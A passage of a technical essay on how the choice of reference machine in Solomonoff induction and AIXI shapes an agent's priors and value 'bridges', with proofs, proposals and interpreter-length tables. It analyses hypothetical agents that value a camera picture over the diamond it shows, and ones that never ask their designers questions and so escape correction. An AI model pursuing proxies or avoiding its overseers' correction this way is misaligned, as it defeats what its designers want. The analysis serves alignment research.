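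The Gödel prior is harmless to AIXI but disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of it. AIXItl searches for proofs that a program never overstates the value of its own policy. It then runs the programs that pass this test and follows the one that reports the highest value. In cycle k, Leike's machine U′ spends k steps searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic. If it finds one, it outputs an impossibly high value; otherwise it runs U as usual. Assuming that arithmetic is consistent, the search never succeeds, so U and U′ always give the same outputs. But a proof in Peano arithmetic that a program never overstates its value would prove that arithmetic is consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out. No program passes, so AIXItl has no policy to follow. All description lengths are the same on the two machines, so no limit on translation constants could exclude U′.

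Leike and Hutter acknowledge another problem with limits on interpreter lengths. One has to measure the lengths from some reference machine, and a bad one would let in other bad machines. They hope their examples will guide the search for a natural machine.

### What prediction and exploration can repair

Part of the defence is that AIXI still learns what happens to it. For every universal prior, its estimate of its own policy's value converges to the true value with probability 1 while it follows that policy. The agent at the left lever learns that this lever yields 0.02, but not what the right lever yields, because on-policy convergence covers only the actions the agent takes.

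AIXI can fail this way even without a contrived machine. Leike reports a theorem by Laurent Orseau that no universal prior makes AIXI learn to act optimally in every computable environment. AIXI eventually rates its current strategy good enough and stops exploring, so it misses any better option that later appears in a part of the world it no longer visits. The dogmatic prior is an extreme case in which AIXI may never explore.

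Exploration helps the agent. Thompson sampling draws one environment at random according to the agent's current probabilities, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again. At the levers, about one draw in a hundred comes from the ordinary part of the prior. Some of these draws lead the agent to pull the right lever, and the first rewarding pull refutes the threat. Leike proves that the expected gap between the value of Thompson sampling and the best possible value tends to zero in every environment in the class, whatever positive prior weights the agent starts with. Another agent, Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, explores whenever it expects to gain enough information, and its average gap tends to zero if its planning horizon grows slowly enough.

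Requiring an agent to learn to act optimally everywhere is dangerous, because it has to try even the actions it expects to be disastrous, in case they lead to something good. Once it falls into a trap it cannot escape, all its actions are equally bad and therefore count as optimal. Leike therefore warns against trusting this kind of optimality too much. He obtains a better guarantee when agents can always recover from their mistakes. In that case, the average reward lost to Thompson sampling's mistakes tends to zero, under some conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards.

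One can also restrict the environments the agent considers. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) restates a theorem that Hutter proved in 2002: if some policy learns to act optimally throughout a class of environments, then AIXI does too. No policy does so for all computable environments, but some do for environments with a fixed set of states in which the agent can always get back to any state, provided it looks further and further ahead over time. An agent that considers only these environments is safe from the dogmatic prior because hell isn't among them. However, its designers must know in advance that the real world has no irreversible mistakes.

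### Agents that predict themselves

AIXI treats its own policy as something outside the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study embedded agents, which predict their own actions along with everything else. If such an agent's prior gives some weight to the true universe, including the agent itself, its predictions converge to the truth with probability 1, but this doesn't cure dogmatism. Meulemans and colleagues prove that for any real environment and any deterministic policies its agents follow, the agents can have beliefs that make each agent's policy the best one by its own lights and that nothing it observes ever contradicts. The result is weaker than the dogmatic theorem in that these beliefs need not come from a universal prior, but it covers whole groups of agents.

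Meulemans and colleagues also study agents that plan only a few steps ahead and rely on predictions of their own behaviour after that. As such an agent learns to predict its own planning, it effectively plans further ahead. The proof that it eventually does as well, judged by its own beliefs, as an agent with unlimited foresight needs a condition. After any action the agent wouldn't normally take, the expected shortfall from the best possible value must not be much larger than after its usual actions. If each reward counts for 90% of the one before, the shortfall must be less than about 11% larger. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) remarked that nobody had shown the original version of this condition, for agents that are not embedded, to hold for any classes of policies and environments. Meulemans and colleagues show that the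 condition fails for embedded agents with a Solomonoff prior, which weights universes by description length. Their convergence proof therefore doesn't cover these agents, though agents that keep lengthening their plans can do without the condition.

They also give an example in which a small difference between two reasonable priors has permanent effects. Two identical agents repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each agent cares only about the current round and assigns a prior probability α to the other being its exact copy. If α is above a certain threshold, both agents eventually start to cooperate and never stop. Otherwise they defect for ever. The threshold is m/(1 + m), where m is the prior probability that an independent opponent would respond to defection by defecting for ever. If m is 0.25, the threshold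 is 0.2, so an α of 0.21 leads to cooperation and an α of 0.19 to defection, a difference of about a seventh of a bit. In the long run, both pairs of agents predict each other correctly.

### A machine rigged in favour of one bridge

Leike and Hutter's theorems are about actions and rewards and don't mention bridge rules, but the same trick gives a construction, not found in their work, that applies to them. For any bridge rule b, we can define a machine V that favors it. If the program is the single bit 0, V outputs b. If the program starts with 1, V removes the 1 and runs the rest on U. V is universal, because any program for U works on V with a 1 in front. The locating cost of b on V is one bit, and the locating cost of every other bridge rule is exactly one bit higher than on U.

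In the earlier tie between a diamond in the vault and a diamond on the vault's camera, suppose that the vault bridge takes 30 bits on U and the camera bridge takes 50, so the locating-cost prior favours the vault by about a million to one. Now let b be the camera bridge. On V it takes 1 bit and the vault bridge takes 31, so the prior favours the camera by about a billion to one. An agent that acts on this prior would rather have a picture of a diamond in front of the camera than a diamond in the vault.

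A small change to V makes b more probable than all its rivals combined. If V runs U only when the program starts with seven 1s, every other bridge needs seven more bits than on U. The rivals' combined weight then can't exceed 2^(−7), because the weights 2^(−K) on U never add up to more than 1. The weight of b is still one half, so the odds in its favour are at least 64 to 1, whatever the world model contains. An interpreter for U takes only seven bits, as with the dogmatic prior at ε = 0.01.

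A limit on interpreter lengths helps more here than against the dogmatic prior. To run V, U needs a program that contains b, so the interpreter must be nearly as long as the description of b on U. For the camera bridge, the interpreter takes at least 49 bits, so a limit of 40 would exclude it. More generally, if no interpreter may exceed C bits, a bridge that takes one bit on V takes at most C + 1 bits on U. A limit of 40 might still allow a machine rigged for a 25-bit bridge, if the few instructions for handling the first bit fit into the remaining 15 bits. The protection also depends on how well U is chosen.

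Exploration helps the agent at the levers, but it doesn't help with this bridge. The dogmatic prior falsely predicts that the right lever leads to hell, and pulling the lever once refutes that prediction. The agent with the diamond can run any experiment, such as opening the vault, covering the camera or staging a robbery, and learn exactly when the picture differs from the contents of the vault. But the two value bridges make the same predictions, so no result changes their odds. An agent using Thompson sampling would occasionally draw the vault bridge and guard the diamond for a while, but the odds would be the same at the next draw.

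The results on intelligence scores and Pareto optimality have no obvious counterpart for bridges. Those results compare policies by the rewards they earn, and AIXI receives its rewards as part of its input, so it never has to work out which things in the world are valuable. Either failure can also occur without the other, since a dogmatic agent can have the right value bridge and never act on it, and an agent with a rigged bridge can explore thoroughly, predict everything correctly and still pursue the wrong thing.

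A badly chosen machine could prevent designers from correcting a value bridge by answering the agent's questions and rewarding it for acting on the answers. Such answers can be evidence against a bridge, just as labels on carbon samples can. But "never ask" is a computable policy, so the dogmatic theorem applies to it. On some universal machines, the agent would expect zero reward forever after its first question, so it would not ask as long as it expected to do tolerably well without asking.

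## Proposals for choosing the machine

A designer who wants to avoid rigged machines needs a way to tell a good machine from a bad one. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, listed identifying "natural" universal machines among the field's unsolved problems. He called it the most important of them and probably the hardest, and wrote that a solution would remove one of the two main criticisms of algorithmic information theory. A modest step would be to list several properties that a good machine should have and prove that some machine has them all. A more ambitious goal is to find the single best machine.

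Work from 2026 still treats the problem as unsolved. Young's *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) offers only a "partial answer". *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), which appeared a month later, fixes one universal machine, as most papers in the field do.

### Machines that emulate one another

Müller, who later wrote *Law without law*, made an attempt at the ambitious goal that Hutter singled out as remarkable. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller begins with a machine much like the one rigged for the camera bridge. Let s be the record of a million coin tosses. The universal prior on an ordinary computer U almost certainly gives s a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000), but on a computer rigged in favour of s it gives at least one half. The smaller probability seems the better answer, and Müller looks for a mathematical reason to prefer it.

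His idea is that bad computers are hard to emulate. The rigged computer can run any program for U after one extra bit, but U needs the million bits of s to emulate the rigged computer. He therefore starts with any universal computer and feeds it one random bit. It then behaves like some computer, perhaps a different one, that reads only the remaining bits. He feeds that computer another random bit, and so on. If one of the two possible bits would lead to a computer that isn't universal, he uses the other. Suppose that in the long run this random walk among computers spends a definite share of its time at each one, wherever it started. One could then average the universal priors of all the computers, weighted by these shares, to get a prior that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

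Müller proved that the walk has no such shares. The proof uses an infinite chain of computers M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on. Mᵢ reads a block of i bits, then turns into U if the bits are all 0 and into the next computer in the chain otherwise. Every computer in the chain is universal because it can reach U. But the chance of leaving the chain is 1/2 at M₁ and halves at each step, so a walk starting at M₁ has a probability of about 29% of staying in the chain forever. Such a walk never returns to an earlier computer, so the long-run share of every computer is zero.

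Some smaller sets of computers do have long-run shares. In one of Müller's examples, every computer in the set restarts as the same home computer whenever a fixed string appears in its input. If the string is 101, the next three random bits match it with probability 1/8, so the walk spends at least an eighth of its time at the home computer. Averaging over a set can also cancel the quirks of single machines. If the set contains, for each computer, another that outputs the same strings with 0s and 1s exchanged, then 10111 and 01000 are equally probable. But someone has to choose the set, which in the restart example means choosing the string and the home computer.

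For sets with long-run shares, Müller also finds that if computer C can imitate D after k extra bits, D's share is at least 2^(−k) times C's. This gives only limited protection against rigged machines. The machine rigged for the camera bridge can imitate U after one extra bit, so if both belong to the set, the inequality allows the rigged machine up to twice U's share.

### Renaming the outputs

Müller also gives a more general argument that doesn't depend on random walks. He starts with a set of computers that has long-run shares and passes every computer's output through a computable rule that exchanges strings with one another. If one computer could imitate another after the extra bits 0110, their modified versions can do so using the same four bits. The modified set therefore has long-run shares too, but each string now has the probability of the string it replaced. Müller compares this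 to recording the state of a box of gas as a string of bits. A physicist may list the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and nothing in the gas makes one format correct. Müller concludes that any attempt to remove the constants will face this ambiguity, and he thinks all such attempts must fail.

We can swap bridges in the same way. Suppose some class of machines favours the vault bridge over the camera bridge by a million to one. If we swap the two in every machine's output, the new class favours the camera bridge by the same ratio.

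Renaming also undermines the demand that natural machines have short interpreters for one another. Suppose a hundred programming languages are called natural because any two of them have interpreters for each other of at most C bits. If one bridge took over 2C fewer bits than another in any of these languages, it would take fewer bits in all of them. But renaming leaves the length of every interpreter within the group unchanged, so there is a second group, with the same limit C, in which the other bridge takes fewer bits. Preferring the first group requires a further machine, as with Leike and Hutter's limits on interpreter lengths.

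Müller's argument is convincing against anyone who hopes to derive the machine from the mathematics of emulation alone, but it doesn't show that every renaming is as good as any other. Hutter mentions an older puzzle of this kind from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green until 2020 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2020 and green afterwards. In a language that has only these two colour words, "all emeralds are grue" is shorter than any way of saying that all emeralds are green. Hardly anyone took this as a reason to expect blue emeralds in 2021. People who reject grue believe that something besides the structure of the language favours green, and the other proposals can be seen as attempts to identify it.

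### A machine fixed by the world

Perhaps some machines are preferable on physical grounds. Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, measures the complexity of a message by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can emit it. The machine might, for example, emit photons towards a sensor that reads each frequency as a letter. To get a prior, Özkural makes the probability of a machine of volume V proportional to e^(−λV), where λ is a positive constant, and adds up the probabilities of all the machines that emit the message. This amounts to using the universe as the reference machine. Özkural also proposes six variants that measure energy or action (energy multiplied by time) instead of volume, some of which include the energy or action needed to build the machine.

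The proposal is partly a reply to the philosopher Panu Raatikainen, who showed that numbering the computable functions in bizarre ways can change the results of algorithmic information theory. Özkural answers that a machine that shuffles the numbering has to store the shuffle somewhere, which takes up space. The same reply would apply to a machine rigged to favor the camera bridge, because part of the machine has to hold the bridge's description, and Özkural's measure counts that part's volume.

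Some arbitrary choices remain, however. Özkural prefers to measure volume in Planck units, which are built from the constants of nature, and considers λ = 1 the unbiased choice, though physical reasons may favour a smaller value. A carbon atom in a diamond takes up about 10^75 Planck volumes. With λ = 1, one extra atom would divide a machine's probability by about e^(10^75), so the smallest machine would get practically all the weight. For an extra atom to only halve the probability, a penalty of one bit, somebody has to set λ to about 5 × 10^(−76). The choice between volume and energy can also matter, since a compact device may use more energy than a bulky one.

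Özkural admits further drawbacks: the universe works at the lowest level, physicists don't yet have a complete description of it, and human-scale problems would be infeasible without prior knowledge. According to Özkural, Solomonoff had also found an objective machine but dismissed it because it contained no prior information. Özkural's solution is to attach a memory bank. A computer with built-in knowledge gives the same probabilities as a plain computer that can read the same knowledge from memory. But this equivalence means that whoever fills the memory bank is in effect choosing a machine. If the memory bank holds a chemistry textbook that defines carbon by its protons and neutrons, the narrow definition of diamond becomes short to specify, just as it is on a machine with a built-in list of isotopes.

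Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, use the world as a machine more directly. They study agents that are patterns inside their environment, and need to measure how complex an agent's behaviour is. The environments they study can carry out any computation and apply the same local rule everywhere. One example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Lewandowski and colleagues treat whichever environment they are studying as the "canonical reference universal machine". This is no problem for their purpose, because a theorist who measures an agent from outside knows which environment it is in.

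An agent that is still learning about its world doesn't know this. It could use a different machine for each world model, built from that model's laws, but then comparing models by Hutter's sum of program lengths would mean comparing lengths measured on different machines. Each model's laws would also add almost nothing to its sum, because a machine built from those laws needs hardly any program to run them. Even an exception to the laws for one day in June would add no length. To compare world models fairly, the agent needs one machine for all of them. In principle, that machine could be based on the true world, which doesn't depend on what the agent believes. But the agent would have to know which world it lives in to use that machine, and it needs the machine to find that out.

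The proposal is more promising for value bridges, because the agent already has a new world model when it has to translate its values, and it can measure all the candidate bridges on the machine that this model supplies. However, not every world model supplies a universal machine. Cai's grid of nine tiles has only 19,683 possible states, far too few to run arbitrary programs. The agent's preferences may also change with the next discovery. If it replaces a model of classical atoms with one of quantum fields, its machine changes too, and the ranking of two definitions of diamond may reverse even though the designers still want the same thing.

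A more basic difficulty is that even a universal world becomes a reference machine only once someone specifies where in it the program is and where the output appears. In the Game of Life, for example, one needs a rule for reading strings of bits off the grid. Özkural acknowledges that the volume measure needs an account of what counts as emitting a message, and Müller points out that there are several inequivalent ways to read an ordinary Turing machine's output off its tape. A rule for reading strings off the grid is itself a bridge rule. One such rule might favor the vault bridge and another the camera bridge, so the agent would have to choose a bridge before it had the machine meant to help it choose bridges.

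### A machine learned from data

Some people choose Python as their reference machine because the known laws of physics seem to have short Python programs. They are informally learning the machine from evidence. Özkural mentions an earlier proposal of this sort, in which Peter Sunehag and Hutter wanted to learn machines on which good programs are short. Young gives a general method, hierarchical Solomonoff induction. It starts from a hyperprior H, which gives a weight to every universal machine, and assigns a sequence x the probability

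P(x) = Σ H(U) · P_U(x),

where P_U is the universal prior on machine U and the sum runs over all the machines. Each observed sequence multiplies the weight of a machine by the probability that the machine gave to that sequence. Every machine then starts afresh on the next sequence, so only the weights carry over what the earlier sequences taught. Young intends this as an ideal model of a system that trains on many separate documents and then has to predict a new one.

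The usual bound on a forecaster's total loss also applies to whole datasets. If the machine that describes exactly how the data arise has a starting weight of 1/1,024, using the average instead of that machine adds less than ten bits to the total loss. Over a thousand sequences, that is less than a hundredth of a bit per sequence.

Young's main theorem is that averaging over machines produces no new priors. Any average of universal priors that gives every universal machine some weight is itself the universal prior on some single machine. This remains true after the weights are updated on data, so learning from data amounts to exchanging one reference machine for another. Conversely, a suitable hyperprior (the weighting over machines) can reproduce any universal prior, however bad, including Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior. It puts nearly all its weight on a slightly adjusted version of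 the target prior and spreads the rest over the other machines. Young acknowledges that the results depend on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depend on the machine. The theorem partly answers Hutter by showing that if some universal machines are specially suited to induction, averaging over all machines with arbitrary weights can't find them.

Young doesn't discuss bridges, but the method would detect the simplest of the rigged machines. That machine reserves half of its probability for the camera bridge, so it gives any unrelated sequence only half the probability that U gives it. Each sequence in the dataset therefore halves the machine's weight relative to U's, and 20 sequences reduce it by a factor of about a million. But someone could rig a machine to favour the camera bridge only when its input is a world model, and otherwise to behave exactly like U. No amount of sensory data would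 lower this machine's weight relative to U's, and the camera bridge would still take one bit to specify.

Learning about value bridges would therefore require a dataset that contains bridges. The history of science provides some. For example, after the discovery of isotopes, chemists kept a single name for all atoms with the same number of protons. A collection of such decisions would favour machines on which the definitions that people chose are short. Suppose the collection includes ten cases in which people wanted an object and could have received a picture of it instead. One machine gave the object bridge a probability of 90% each time, and another gave it 10%. The ten cases multiply the odds in favour of the first machine by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. If the first machine also gives objects a higher probability than pictures when the object is a diamond, the agent will choose the vault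 bridge, even if none of the ten cases involved diamonds.

This is a real advantage of learning the machine, but it has limits. Imagine a third machine that favours the object in all ten cases but favours the picture when the object is in a vault. It predicted the ten decisions as well as the first machine did, so the hyperprior still sets the odds between them. As with labels, an agent that takes the decisions as a guide to its designers' values also relies on another bridge rule.

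### An objective standard of simplicity

Most people would dismiss this third machine as needlessly complicated. Unless they mean complicated relative to some other machine, they are appealing to a kind of simplicity that no machine defines. Simplicity realism holds that this kind of simplicity exists, that all sufficiently intelligent reasoners could discover which hypotheses are simpler than others, and that some programming languages capture this ordering better than others. According to a realist, green really is simpler than grue, and a machine with a bridge rule built into it measures simplicity incorrectly.

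An example in Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) shows the attraction of this view. A friend says that there is a 50% chance that Bigfoot is standing in the next room. On some contrived machine, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot next door have a very short program. Unlimited evidence would change the friend's mind, but Matolcsi has to decide now whether to go in, and wants a better answer than that the friend is using a different machine. A realist can answer that the friend's machine is wrong. Matolcsi doesn't give this answer, and says that the choice of machine is a problem for every formal prior he can think of.

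The best evidence for realism about simplicity is that people largely agree about what is simple. Almost everyone prefers green to grue, for instance. But people have similar brains and grew up in the same world, so they would probably agree even if simplicity were not objective. A realist might also cite the models of computation that mathematicians invented independently and then proved equivalent, but the equivalence concerns what the models can compute, and program lengths still differ between them. Nobody has said how to measure this objective simplicity either, which is awkward for realism because description length was supposed to be the measure.

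Realism, if true, would help most in choosing between theories that make the same predictions. Everyone could in principle find out which of two such theories is simpler, and if simpler worlds are more likely to exist, everyone would have a reason to believe it. Realism would settle less about value bridges. Suppose the camera bridge is objectively five bits simpler than the vault bridge, perhaps because a picture is only a pattern of light at a known place. Every intelligent reasoner could discover this, but the designers would still want the diamond, so agents could all agree with one another without agreeing with the people who built them.

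Matolcsi suggests replacing difficult questions about probability with questions about bets. These bets work best when they pay out in something one values for its own sake, such as a new happy planet far from Earth. If I am indifferent between a bet that creates such a planet if hyperinflation occurs and one that creates it if a ten-sided die shows 1, my probability of hyperinflation is 10%. Matolcsi notes that this method fails for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside or outside the simulation. Value bridges raise a similar problem. An agent that asks how many diamonds it would stake on the broad definition of carbon must first decide whether a carbon-14 crystal would count as payment.

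### The machine as part of one's values

The remaining proposal accepts that the choice of machine is arbitrary and moves it to where arbitrary choices are allowed. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai observes that a universal prior is supposed to describe someone who has learned nothing yet. But anyone who inspected the prior could infer which universal machine was used to define it, and it is hard to say where that information came from. It might have come from evolution, which could have built useful knowledge into our genes. Dai replies that if we can trust this knowledge, evolution must itself have worked roughly like a reasoner learning from experience, and then its own starting point would have to represent total ignorance.

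Dai considers four things that the weights on possible worlds could mean: the chance that each world is the only real one, the chance that I am in each world if all of them are real, each world's degree of reality, or how much I care about each world. The weights seem arbitrary on every reading, but Dai leans towards the last because people are allowed to have arbitrary values. On this view, nicknamed "simplicity as love", calling a world simple means saying that you care about it more.

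The change does not affect how an agent calculates. To compare two actions, an agent multiplies each world's weight by the value of what happens there and adds up the results, so only the products matter. A weight of 0.8 and a value of 1 lead to the same choices as a weight of 0.4 and a value of 2. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could not tell how much of a product was belief and how much was care.

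A commenter objected that if the weights are a matter of taste, one might as well care only about worlds in which everything goes well. The reply was that people don't in fact care only about such worlds, just as they don't give everything infinite utility, though that would be equally convenient. The discussion also argued that someone who became convinced that all possible worlds exist probably wouldn't put all their money into lottery tickets, which suggests that they already care more about worlds with simple laws. This defence is reasonable because we can't change what we care about just by deciding to. But it relies on people happening to have fairly sensible weights, and a machine that someone has built needn't have them.

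The proposal is natural for value bridges. In the earlier example, the prior on U gave the broad definition of carbon about 94% of the weight. On Dai's reading, this figure is how much the agent values carbon-14 diamond compared with ordinary diamond, not its confidence that carbon-14 diamond counts as diamond. The agent then can't be wrong about the correct definition, because there is no fact about which definition is correct, and two agents with different machines just want different things.

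This proposal helps the designers much less. They want the diamond in the vault, and if their agent cares about the picture instead, it doesn't help them that the agent hasn't made a mistake. The proposal makes the reference machine part of the specification of the agent's values, and the designers can get it wrong like any other part. Dai concedes that the proposal may only add one more hard problem about values to those we already have, and that this problem may never be solved.

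The view requires care to vary with program length. Suppose that a vast universe contains two similar towns, and a program needs 20 more bits to locate the second than the first. If we weight people by 2^(−length), each inhabitant of the second town matters about a millionth as much as an inhabitant of the first. These weights are easier to accept as odds about which town I live in than as a measure of how much the people in each town matter. A machine with a different built-in landmark would reverse the weights, and very few people would want their concern for others to depend on the choice of machine.

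Someone who dislikes these weights can give the two towns equal weight, because values don't have to follow program lengths. (In an infinite universe, equal weights can't add up to a finite total, so some people would have to count for less.) But giving up program length in ethics also removes the reason for preferring short value bridges. If the designers are free to choose the weights, they might as well say directly which bridge they want. They could instead keep the locating-cost prior and choose its machine carefully, for example by checking that it gives the vault a lower locating cost than the camera. But to do this, they must already know which bridge is right.

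## Are the constants small next to the cost of finding something?

None of these proposals picks out one machine without an arbitrary choice. That choice would matter little if translation constants were small compared with the cost of locating things. Published figures suggest that the constants can be small compared with the length of a whole theory of physics, but they are not small compared with the length of an address inside a universe.

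### The length of an address

Hutter estimates how many bits it takes to locate one person by finding first the star, then the planet, then the person. The program sorts all stars by date of creation and gives the Sun's number in the list. Hutter takes the current number of stars to be about 10^11 × 10^11 and triples it to allow for earlier generations, so the Sun's number is at most 3 × 10^22 and takes 75 bits. Picking out Earth from eight planets takes 3 more bits, and picking out one person from 7 billion takes 33, for a total of 111 bits.

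No machine could make such addresses much shorter for most stars. There are fewer than 2^64 strings shorter than 64 bits, so on any machine at most about one star in 1,600 has a program that short. This limit doesn't rule out a short program for any particular star, since for each star there is a machine that locates it with a one-bit program.

The 111 bits also exclude the code the program needs to recognise stars, planets and people in a record of particles. This code could easily be longer than the address.

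An address can instead be a coordinate in space and time, which Hutter expects to take more bits but "still only very few". The observable universe is about 8.8 × 10^26 metres across, so picking out one metre along that length takes 90 bits, and doing so in three directions takes 270. The universe is about 14 billion years old, so picking out one second of its history takes 59 bits. A coordinate accurate to a metre and a second therefore takes 329 bits. One accurate to the Planck length and the Planck time, the natural units of quantum gravity, takes 821 bits. If the observer is a camera, specifying its orientation to the nearest degree adds about 25 bits.

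### The length of an interpreter

The shortest published interpreters are for languages designed to be tiny. The lambda calculus is a programming language in which everything is a function. In *Binary Lambda Calculus*, Tromp writes its programs in bits: 00 begins a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a row of 1s ending in a 0 refers to a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is written 0010. A universal machine for this language takes 232 bits, or 29 bytes.

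That figure describes a language in terms of itself, so it isn't a translation constant. The table adds figures from Tromp's page and from an earlier paper, *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). Combinatory logic is an even sparser language, with two basic functions and no variables. Brainfuck is a deliberately awkward language with eight instructions, and BLC8 is a version of the binary lambda calculus that reads bytes.

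| Language interpreted | Language of the interpreter | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 |
| Brainfuck | BLC8 | 829 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Itself | 232 |
| Combinatory logic | Itself | 272 |
| Brainfuck | Itself | 1,269 |
| Turing machines, in Roger Penrose's code | Itself | 5,495 |

Only the figures of 124 and 829 are for interpreters between two different languages, and each covers one direction. Tromp leaves writing a BLC8 interpreter in Brainfuck "as an exercise for die-hard Brainfuck programmers". One could get a lambda-calculus interpreter in combinatory logic by translating an existing one, but translation makes programs longer. The 124-bit interpreter grows to 275 bits, or 536 with a cruder method, so the constant in that direction is probably several hundred bits.

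All these lengths are upper bounds, since somebody may find a shorter program. Tromp's universal machine took 236 bits in 2006. Leonid Levin, one of the founders of the theory, wanted a measure that would differ from other natural measures by a few hundred bits at most, and the figures for tiny languages roughly fit that hope. Interpreters for practical languages are much longer. LambdaLisp, a Lisp interpreter written in the binary lambda calculus, takes 163,654 bits, largely because it includes many convenient features.

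Even the smallest measured constant, 124 bits, is longer than Hutter's address for a person. The Brainfuck constant is about as long as a coordinate at the Planck scale. Overheads on a single machine can be just as large. Tromp proves that a binary lambda calculus program can produce any number n, in the form such programs use for counting, in at most 139 bits plus the length of a code for n that marks its own end. For the Sun's number, that code takes up to 89 bits, so the bound is 228 bits, three times Hutter's figure.

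The constants look much smaller next to world models. Hutter guesses that the standard model with gravity takes 20,000 bytes, or 160,000 bits, and 829 bits is about half a per cent of that.

### How large a gap is safe

The constants should be compared with the difference in length between bridges rather than their total lengths, because the choice between bridges depends on that difference. Suppose the diamond and the camera are in the same room, and each bridge contains a 329-bit coordinate. The coordinates cancel, so the difference comes from whatever else the bridges contain, such as a description of a carbon lattice in one and of a pattern of light in the other. It could be a few bits even if both bridges are thousands of bits long.

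The invariance theorem limits how far a change of machine can alter this gap. As before, c is an interpreter for V that runs on U, and d is an interpreter for U that runs on V. Suppose bridge a is cheaper than bridge b on V, by a gap of

G_V = K_V(b | w) − K_V(a | w).

On U, a can cost at most |c| bits more and b at most |d| bits less, so

G_U ≥ G_V − (|c| + |d|).

If the gap on V is larger than the sum of the two constants, a also takes fewer bits on U. To guarantee odds of at least 1,000 to 1 in favor of a on U, the gap on V must exceed that sum by ten bits.

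The known interpreters for BLC8 and Brainfuck can guarantee that both languages rank two bridge rules the same way only if the rules' lengths differ by more than 829 bits plus the unmeasured constant for the other direction. If that constant were also 829 bits, the threshold would be 1,658 bits. Two rules can't differ by more than the length of the longer one, so there is no guarantee when both are shorter than the threshold. This includes any two bare addresses, even at the Planck scale.

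The condition does rule out wildly arbitrary bridges. A bridge that labels each of 10,000 objects as valuable or worthless by a coin toss almost certainly takes close to 10,000 bits. A competing rule of 500 bits is about 9,500 bits shorter on one machine, and at least 7,842 bits shorter on the other if the threshold is 1,658. But designers worry about pictures of diamonds and carbon-14, where the gap may be 20 bits or four, and seldom have to worry about an agent that values a random list of objects.

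### When the interpreter's length cancels

The safety condition assumes that the change of machine penalises one bridge and helps the other, each as much as possible. The best defence of the constants is that this would be an odd coincidence. If we put the interpreter c in front of the shortest programs for a and b on V, both run on U and both are |c| bits longer, so the gap between them is unchanged.

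The gap can change only if U has a shorter way to produce one of the bridges. Let σ(b) be the number of bits that U saves on b compared with the interpreted program, so that

σ(b) = K_V(b | w) + |c| − K_U(b | w),

and define σ(a) in the same way. Neither saving is negative, and the new gap is

G_U = G_V + σ(a) − σ(b).

If a is 10 bits shorter than b on V, and switching to U shortens a by 30 bits and b by 28, then a is 12 bits shorter than b on U. The ranking reverses only if the switch shortens b more than a and the difference exceeds the original gap.

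The machine rigged for the camera bridge fits this formula. It runs ordinary programs after one extra bit, so it saves nothing on the vault bridge. It saves 50 bits on the camera bridge, because a single 0 replaces a 51-bit interpreted program. The vault bridge, which was 20 bits shorter than the camera bridge, is 30 bits longer on this machine.

An interpreter for this machine must contain nearly the whole description of the camera bridge, so a machine picked by chance is unlikely to be rigged in this way. Suppose we pick a machine V by tossing coins to write its interpreter on U. That interpreter followed by V's shortest program for b is a program for b on U, and all the programs for b on U have a combined weight of about 2^(−K_U(b | w)), up to a constant factor. The machines whose shortest program for b is at least n bits shorter than U's can therefore have a combined weight of at most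 about 2^(−n), up to the same factor. For a saving of 49 bits, 2^(−49) is about one in 560 trillion. But the calculation weights machines by the length of their interpreters on U, so it will reassure only someone who already trusts U.

A more practical weakness is that cancellation applies only to bridges that run on U through an interpreter, and short bridges hardly ever do. If a bridge takes 60 bits in Brainfuck, the interpreted version takes 889 bits in BLC8, and a programmer could almost certainly write a shorter one directly in BLC8. If the same is true of its rival, neither bridge includes the interpreter, so there is no shared prefix to cancel. The gap between them then depends on how well each language suits each bridge.

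In one of Tromp's examples, a binary lambda calculus program of 167 bits prints an endless sequence with a 1 at each prime-numbered position. A program that lists the primes in the programming language Haskell takes 23 characters, or 184 bits. The outputs differ slightly in form, but the programs differ in length by only 17 bits, far less than the length of any Haskell interpreter. This suggests that the bound given by the invariance theorem is much larger than the actual differences between ordinary languages.

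Still, 17 bits corresponds to odds of 131,072 to 1. If changing the language lengthened one bridge rule by 17 bits and didn't affect its rival, it would reverse any smaller lead the first rule had. The Haskell program is short partly because it uses a library function that removes duplicates from a list. Nobody added that function to favour prime numbers, so a machine can have special short codes without anyone rigging it.

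### Experiments with small machines

Some researchers have tested whether different kinds of computer agree about which short strings are simple. They ran many tiny machines and counted how often each string appeared. Simple strings should appear more often, for the same reason that a universal prior gives them more weight.

Delahaye and Zenil (2007), in *On the Kolmogorov-Chaitin Complexity for short sequences*, ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and samples of up to 100,000 three-state machines. They compared these with cellular automata, including all 256 that use only a cell and its nearest neighbours. They cut the outputs into short pieces and counted how often each piece appeared. Among four-bit pieces, both kinds of machine produced 0000 and 1111 most often, followed by 0101 and 1010. Delahaye and Zenil called the two rankings strongly correlated but gave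 no coefficient. They conjectured that larger samples and more sophisticated machines would converge on a single distribution, which would define the complexity of short strings without any constant.

Zenil and Delahaye's next comparison, in *On the Algorithmic Nature of the World* (2009), was less encouraging. It used 2,000 each of three-state Turing machines, cellular automata and tag systems, which repeatedly delete symbols from the front of a string and add others at the end. The Turing machines and cellular automata ran for 100 steps each. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two kinds of machine put the strings in the same order and around 0 if their orders are unrelated.

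| String length | Turing machines and cellular automata | Turing machines and tag systems | Cellular automata and tag systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
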